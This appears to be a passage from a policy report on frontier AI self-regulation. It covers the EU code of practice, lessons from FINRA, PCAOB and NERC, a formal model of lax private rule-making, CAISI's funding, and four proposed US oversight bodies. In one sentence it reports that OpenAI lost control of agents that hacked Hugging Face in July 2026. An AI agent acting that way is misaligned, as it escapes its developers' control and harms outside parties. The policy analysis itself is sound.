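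The definition gives outsiders a way to raise the standard, which they would not have if good practice were based only on the industry's own habits. But most of the relevant research happens inside the leading companies, which can decide what to publish. The code also lets each developer define its own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, as California does. Unlike in California, the developer must justify those choices to a public office that can reject them.

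If the AI Office had found the code inadequate, the Commission could have issued its own "common rules" for these duties, a power similar to the one it has over standards. That possibility gave developers a reason to cooperate, since they might have liked the Commission's rules less.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

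Breaking a promise in the code is not an offence in itself, and the Commission still has to show that the developer broke the Act. But the Act's duties are broad, so the code is the obvious standard for judging signatories, and probably non-signatories such as Meta as well. A developer that rejected outside testing, for example, would have to explain why its own approach was as good.

The European Commission has also begun to publish detailed guidance on the code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the commitment on who inside a company must manage systemic risk. Developers must assign responsibility for overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The report interprets these four roles partly by drawing on other safety-critical industries, and turns them into a checklist.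 This makes it harder for developers to settle the meaning of a vague commitment through their own practice, although the report does not bind courts.

### Whether independent drafting reduced industry influence

The changes between drafts give mixed evidence. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, and several MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code requires developers to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the code did not restore discrimination to the main list.

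The copyright chapter also became weaker. The third draft called for developers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether datasets they obtained from others had been collected in line with website owners' restrictions on copying. The final version dropped this provision.

The final code largely kept the third draft's requirement for outside testing, even though CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, had criticised that draft's "burdensome external risk assessments". Independent evaluators must test a model with systemic risk unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a loophole, since a developer has some control over how attractive the work is to evaluators. Even so, the code is a stricter starting point than Google's proposal for the United States,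 under which audits would initially check only whether a developer had followed its own framework.

None of this proves what caused each change. The US government also lobbied against the code, the chairs may have been convinced by some of the companies' arguments, and no one asked an industry committee to write a rival code for comparison. But the code kept compulsory outside testing, a costly rule that a committee of developers would probably have removed. Independent drafting seems to have limited the companies' influence without ending it.

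The arrangement is not secure, because the AI Act does not require independent chairs. Under the Act, the AI Office may invite developers to help draw up codes, and civil society, academics and others may support the process. The AI Office chose to put outside experts in charge, but it could let developers draft the next version themselves.

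## Which design features limit capture, and whether they carry over to AI

Many of the older bodies have safeguards with a firmer legal basis than the independence of the EU code's drafters, though the details vary widely.

| Body | Who chooses its board | Who pays | What the public authority can do | Who checks compliance | What forced reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASB | Trustees of a separate foundation | Public companies, by law | SEC can overrule a standard or write its own | Auditors and the SEC | Enron and WorldCom frauds |
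| FINRA | Members elect some industry governors; the board fills the public seats | Member firms | SEC approves most rules and can edit or add to them | FINRA | Nasdaq pricing scandal |
| PCAOB | SEC | Mostly public companies, by law | SEC approves every rule and can edit or add to them | PCAOB | Enron |
| NERC | A committee of members elects trustees from outside the industry | Electricity customers | FERC can order a standard or send one back, but cannot edit or write one | NERC and its regional bodies | 2003 blackout |
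| HISA | Its own nominating committee and board | Racing industry | FTC can edit or add to rules | HISA and a separate drug-testing body | Racing scandals, then a 2022 court ruling |
| Joint Commission | The Commission itself, without CMS | Hospitals it inspects | CMS writes the federal requirements and can withdraw its approval of the accreditor | Joint Commission, with state inspectors repeating a sample until 2020 | Missed deficiencies that GAO reported in 2004 |
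| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies | Partly buyers of the standards | Commission can request a standard, refuse to cite it or write a substitute | Often the company itself | Late AI standards |

Reform followed a public failure in nearly every case, and it often changed several things at once. The NASD gained a public majority, professional hearing officers and more money for surveillance at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The evidence for each feature is therefore graded below as strong where a study or a clear sequence of events isolates its effect, mixed where the feature worked in some cases and failed in others, and weak where the case for it is mostly argument.

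### Board seats and funding

The evidence that independent board members limit capture is mixed. The NASD tolerated its market makers' conduct while member firms had a guaranteed majority on its board, which is the best argument for removing that majority. But examiners still missed the Stanford fraud after public members gained a majority. One of the five warnings they mishandled came from the SEC, according to a commentary from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. NERC's trustees all come from outside the industry, yet companies vote on each standard before the trustees see it. Control of the drafting may matter more than control of the board, and the relative strictness of the EU's code supports this view.

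Independence can also weaken accountability. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argues that FINRA is no longer accountable to brokers, as a true self-regulatory body would be, and has never been accountable to the public in the way a government agency is (Peirce, in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*). Thomas's proposed AI board would have the same weakness. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. These rules would protect members from the president, but they would also protect a board that had gradually come to share the industry's views, a danger that Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift".

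Strong evidence supports compulsory funding, but only as a way to prevent firms from blocking oversight by withholding money. In 2000 the accounting profession refused to pay for an investigation it disliked, and the investigation stopped. Since Congress made the FASB's and PCAOB's fees compulsory, no company has been able to stop either body's work by refusing to pay. The fee must also go to a body that firms cannot replace with a more lenient one, whereas hospitals can switch accreditors.

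The drawback is that officials gain the power over funding that the firms have lost. An SEC chairman pressed the PCAOB into cutting its budget, and House Republicans tried to block the FASB's fee over one disclosure rule. Thomas's statutory minimum would protect an AI body from the worst of this pressure, though the supervising agency he proposes would still approve each budget.

### Powers over the rules

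American law requires some form of agency override, but the evidence that it limits capture is mixed. The European Commission used its power against the industry when it ruled an international AI standard unsuitable, but the SEC acted on behalf of oil producers who wanted a looser rule than the FASB's. An override gives the final decision to whoever runs the agency, so it helps the public only if that person wants better rules than the private body does.

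The evidence that it helps to give an overseer the power to order a rule is also mixed, though more encouraging. NERC produced a standard on physical attacks 77 days after FERC ordered one, but took a decade to produce one on cold weather without an order. Part of the difference may be that protecting a few substations is a smaller job than protecting thousands of power stations from frost. Orders also seem to need deadlines with consequences. FERC waited years for NERC to clarify one footnote, and CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadline without having any of their work taken away.

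A hurried order can produce a narrow rule, as FERC's order on physical attacks did. An AI body told to write a cyberattack test in 90 days might write one that covers only the attacks it already knows how to measure.

### Inspection, later jobs and openness

Independent inspection has the strongest evidence of the seven features. Three studies of auditors, using different methods, found improvements associated with PCAOB inspections. Hospital patients admitted while inspectors were on site were slightly less likely to die. Repeat inspections of hospitals also found that accreditors often missed serious problems, which suggests that somebody needs to check the inspectors.

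However, inspection can have unwanted effects. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) compares two ways of keeping an agent honest. A customer can punish poor results by damaging the agent's reputation, or someone can investigate whether the agent committed fraud. Investigations are costly but more precise, because they punish only agents found to have cheated. When the agents' own organisation runs the investigations, they can displace reputational penalties and leave customers worse off. Something similar could happen if business customers stopped asking a developer hard questions because its model had passed an industry test.

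An agency that leaves inspection to a private body can also lose its own expertise. The Mercatus commentary argues that the SEC knows less about what brokers are doing because FINRA does the routine work of writing rules, examining firms and punishing them. The commentary favors relying less on such bodies, but a smaller remedy is for the agency to inspect some firms itself.

There is only weak evidence that limits on changing employers reduce capture. The leak of inspection plans to KPMG is a good reason to want such limits, but it does not show that a longer ban would have prevented the leak, and nobody has compared regulators with long and short bans. In AI, such a ban would cover a large share of the people worth hiring. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should put SB 53 into practice, lists 18 writers and advisers.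 By the time it appeared, one had gone to work for Anthropic and another for OpenAI. This suggests that the field is small, though it is not evidence that the report is biased. A strict ban could limit a regulator to hiring people who have never tested a frontier model or who never expect to work for a developer again.

The evidence on openness is mixed. Newspaper reports that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding odd-eighth quotes seem to have narrowed spreads within a day, and clients of accounting firms reacted to published peer reviews. Clients did not react the same way to the PCAOB's less informative reports, and many repeat offenders have kept working despite FINRA's public register. Publication seems to help most when it shows readers which firms are worse and they can take their business elsewhere. It can also do harm if the details help attackers, which is a more serious concern for AI and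 the electric grid than for accounting.

### A model of lax self-regulation

Most of these features work only if a public authority is willing to use its powers. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents a mathematical model of what happens with and without that willingness.

The agents are people such as brokers, who could cheat the customers they serve. A private body first decides how likely it is to investigate an agent for fraud and how heavily it will punish cheating. The agents then compete for customers by offering the most attractive contracts they can under that policy. The body aims to make its members, the agents, as well off as possible.

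A self-regulatory body controlled by the agents it oversees chooses to investigate them less often than customers would want. Customers then have to keep agents honest in another way, such as a contract that leaves the agent enough of the profit that cheating isn't worth the risk. Competitors can't win customers by offering to take a smaller share, because they work under the same weak policy and a customer who paid them less would have no reason to trust them. Control over enforcement therefore gives the agents "substantial market power", even if they compete on everything else.

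DeMarzo and colleagues then add to their model a government that can investigate fraud itself. The private body responds by enforcing more strictly, "just enough to pre-empt any government enforcement", so the government gets a stricter policy without having to act. An agency that never uses its powers may therefore be very effective or completely ineffective, and we can't tell which from its record of interventions. The SEC's reluctance to edit FINRA's rules, for example, is consistent with both explanations.

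*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2016) reports a laboratory experiment on the model and concludes that its predictions "are borne out". The experiment is evidence that people respond to these incentives as the theory expects, but it cannot show whether a real agency's threat is strong enough to matter.

The following illustration is much simpler than the published model, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an agency wants a rule of strictness G. It gains b for each unit of shortfall it corrects, and it pays k to act, in staff time, money and political effort. If the private body adopts a rule of strictness s, the agency will step in only when

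b × (G − s) > k

The private body wants the loosest rule that it can keep, so it offers

s = G − k/b

With G = 10 and b = 2, the results are:

| Cost of acting (k) | Shortfall the agency accepts (k/b) | Strictness of the private rule (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |

When the agency's cost of acting, k, is 12, a private rule of 4 leaves a shortfall of 6. Correcting that shortfall would be worth 12 to the agency, which equals the cost, so the agency leaves the rule alone. If the rule were 3, correcting the shortfall would be worth 14, and the agency would act. The agency has the same legal powers in every row of the table, but a weak agency gets weak private rules because using those powers costs it more.

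The private rule also depends on b. If a new agency head cares half as much about closing the gap, b falls to 1, and the private rule at k = 4 falls from 8 to 6. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) notes that Google wants its FARO to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". A supervising agency with the same instructions would gain less from correcting a lax safety rule, so it would accept a larger shortfall.

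The illustration assumes that the private body knows how much the agency will tolerate. If it had to guess, the body would probably leave some margin for error. The illustration also assumes that the agency wants stricter rules than the industry does, which was not true of the officials who pressed the FASB to retreat.

AI also differs from the published model because many victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would have no dealings with the developer. Unlike the model's cheated customers, who chose an agent and agreed a contract, these victims could not demand better terms or take their business elsewhere. Developers would therefore have less to lose from lax rules than brokers do, unless courts made them pay for the damage.

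### What it would cost the US government to act

For frontier AI, k depends largely on CAISI, which both Thomas and OpenAI want to build on. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

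The think tank IFP puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, including a temporary loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

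IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. CAISI's entire $15 million budget would therefore pay for about 42 people and leave nothing for computing. If a private standards body paid 50 engineers the $1 million each that Thomas suggests, their pay alone would be more than three times that budget. By comparison, the budgets of FINRA and the SEC are roughly similar.

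CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking two White House officials about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into White House offices, citing trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information.

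Some people told the Associated Press that a closer connection to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. They may be right, and the added influence and money would lower k. Critics feared that officials might change or suppress its findings to please the technology industry, which would lower b. The critics have the stronger case for now, since CAISI has become less open and its budget has not yet grown.

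The government could still act without CAISI, as it did in June with existing export controls. It can therefore stop a release easily, but would find it hard to write a good testing rule. An AI standards body under this kind of supervisor would try hard to avoid an incident that embarrassed the White House. It would have much less reason to worry about a weak test if few people outside the industry could recognise the weakness.

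### How frontier AI differs from the older industries

According to Hammond, FINRA oversaw nearly 4,000 firms and 639,680 brokers in 2016. An AI body might have a dozen members, three of which are already planning SAFA together, and a few firms can trade favours more easily than thousands can. FINRA can also expel a small firm without disturbing the market, whereas suspending a leading AI developer would disrupt many businesses, so members of an AI body might doubt that it would ever do so.

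Thomas replies that developers want their rivals scrutinised. Each rule costs some firms more than others, so at least one developer will usually gain from enforcing it. This is an advantage, but Nasdaq's market makers were also rivals, and many of them cooperated in harassing the firms that offered better prices. Auditing offers a better reply, because four firms audit most large American companies and inspections still seem to have improved their work. But those inspections are carried out by the PCAOB, whose inspectors do not answer to a board that the firms elect.

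The pace of change is a second difficulty, and a good argument for private rule-writing is that it can be fast. *Allocating Law-Making Powers*, a theoretical paper, offers another argument, finding that self-regulation becomes relatively more efficient when politics is more polarised and populist, and when it is less certain how institutions will carry out the law. CAISI's year fits that description fairly well. Still, private bodies have often been slow when nobody pressed them. The PCAOB kept some of the auditors' own standards for more than twenty years, and a frontier AI test might be out of date within months.

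Secrecy makes failures harder for outsiders to notice. Two academics exposed the odd-eighths problem using price data that researchers could study, but outsiders could not do the same with a model that a company uses only internally. Inspection by Thomas's examiners would largely answer this objection, since the PCAOB can inspect auditors' files even though they are also private. The examiners would need statutory authority, though, because a voluntary body can only request access.

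The shortage of outside experts is harder to overcome. IFP describes a large gap between what developers and the government know. It reports that the agency responsible for defending America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, although Mythos was a large advance in cyberattack capability. Supporters of private standard-setters usually propose higher pay to attract experts. Thomas would also borrow staff from member companies for the committees that draft rules, and might license the companies' safety officers so that they have a professional reputation to protect.

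Those measures would give the private body more expertise without giving any to its supervisor. In the illustration, k would stay high because the agency would still struggle to judge the body's tests or write better ones. High private salaries could even raise k by drawing people out of CAISI. The borrowed staff would return to their employers, which helps keep knowledge current but risks exposing held-out tests. Congress would need to raise the agency's pay and budget when it created the private body.

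Reform in the older industries usually came after the harm. Investors could bear their losses, but the Texas freeze of 2021 killed people, and a severe AI catastrophe might not leave the same chance to learn from it. Defenders of private standard-setting can answer that AI has already produced warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Obernolte said this underlined the urgency of CAISI's work. But warnings help only if someone is required to act on them. The incidents of 2026 led to a voluntary agreement in September, much as an earlier Texas freeze, in 2011, had led to voluntary advice.

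Open-weight and foreign models are partly beyond the reach of any American body. Thomas concedes that blocking will not stop a determined user from reaching a foreign model, but argues that rules for cloud companies and businesses would still cover most use and much of the risk. That is probably true for accidents and careless deployment. The rules would do less about deliberate attacks, because determined users are the people a rule against AI-assisted weapons needs to stop. An ordinary public agency would have the same weakness, so it is more a reason for international agreements than an objection to private rule-writing.

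Thomas would keep foreign companies off the board, partly because their staff could not get security clearances for the most sensitive tests. For the long run, he supports Google's idea that each country should test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to hesitate before accepting the judgement of a body that American developers pay for. A stronger CAISI would also help, since foreign governments could rely on its checks instead of the industry's assurances.

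### The four proposals against the evidence

| Feature and evidence | Google's FARO | Hassabis | Thomas | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats (mixed) | Independent and industry members, with no ratio | Independent experts and open-source representatives | Independent majority of two or three seats | Undecided |
| Compulsory funding (strong, but narrow) | Industry funding | Mostly industry funding | Levy on computing power, with limits in law | No legal power to charge |
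| Override (mixed) | "Ultimate veto" | Federal oversight, without detail | Agency approves every rule and can make limited edits | None |
| Power to order a rule (mixed) | Not set out | Not set out | Yes, with a deadline, and the agency can write its own | None |
| Independent inspection (strong) | Outside auditors, who at first check each developer against its own framework | Standards body tests models, with developers' help at first | Body's own examiners, including for internal models | Accredited auditors; own testing undecided |
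| Limits on changing employers (weak) | Not set out | Not set out | Not set out; companies lend staff | Not set out |
| Openness (mixed) | Confidential audit reports | Not set out | Public comment on the agency's requests for rules | Incident-reporting rules; publication not set out |

Thomas's design does best, partly because it is the most detailed. It also has the most credible answer to the model's main problem. His agency could write rules itself, enforce them directly against developers, and punish the private body for neglecting its duties. DeMarzo and colleagues' result suggests that the agency might seldom need to use these powers. But the agency would grow out of CAISI, and at CAISI's present size the threat of using them would not be very convincing. The design needs a larger budget for the agency as much as it needs the right statutory wording.

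The weakest part of Google's FARO is its early audits, which would leave out much of what made PCAOB inspections useful, even though inspections are the feature with the strongest evidence. Gondwe would add a public-interest majority on the board, funding required by law and administered independently, published audit summaries, and limits on people moving between the FARO and the companies, all of which would be compatible with Google's basic plan. Of these, the funding change has the best evidence behind it, but it would do little to improve the early audits.

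Hassabis would have the standards body test models itself, which is a better starting point than checking each company against its own promises. Held-out tests would improve this approach. But his plan leaves out most of the powers that would let a public authority correct the body if its tests were too easy.

SAFA would depend on its founders for money, access and members, however respected its leaders were. 李 quotes a sceptic who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation. In the DeMarzo model, a body that operates without the threat of government action chooses the lenient policy its members prefer. SAFA's founders may be more cautious than the model's agents because a disaster would hurt them too, but a developer that no longer wanted to follow a strict rule could leave.

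SAFA may not stay entirely private. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman who is now director of national intelligence, leads the White House's AI work and may allow the industry to establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If he approved SAFA without giving an agency the staff and legal power to correct its rules, SAFA's founders would gain official backing and still decide how strict to be.
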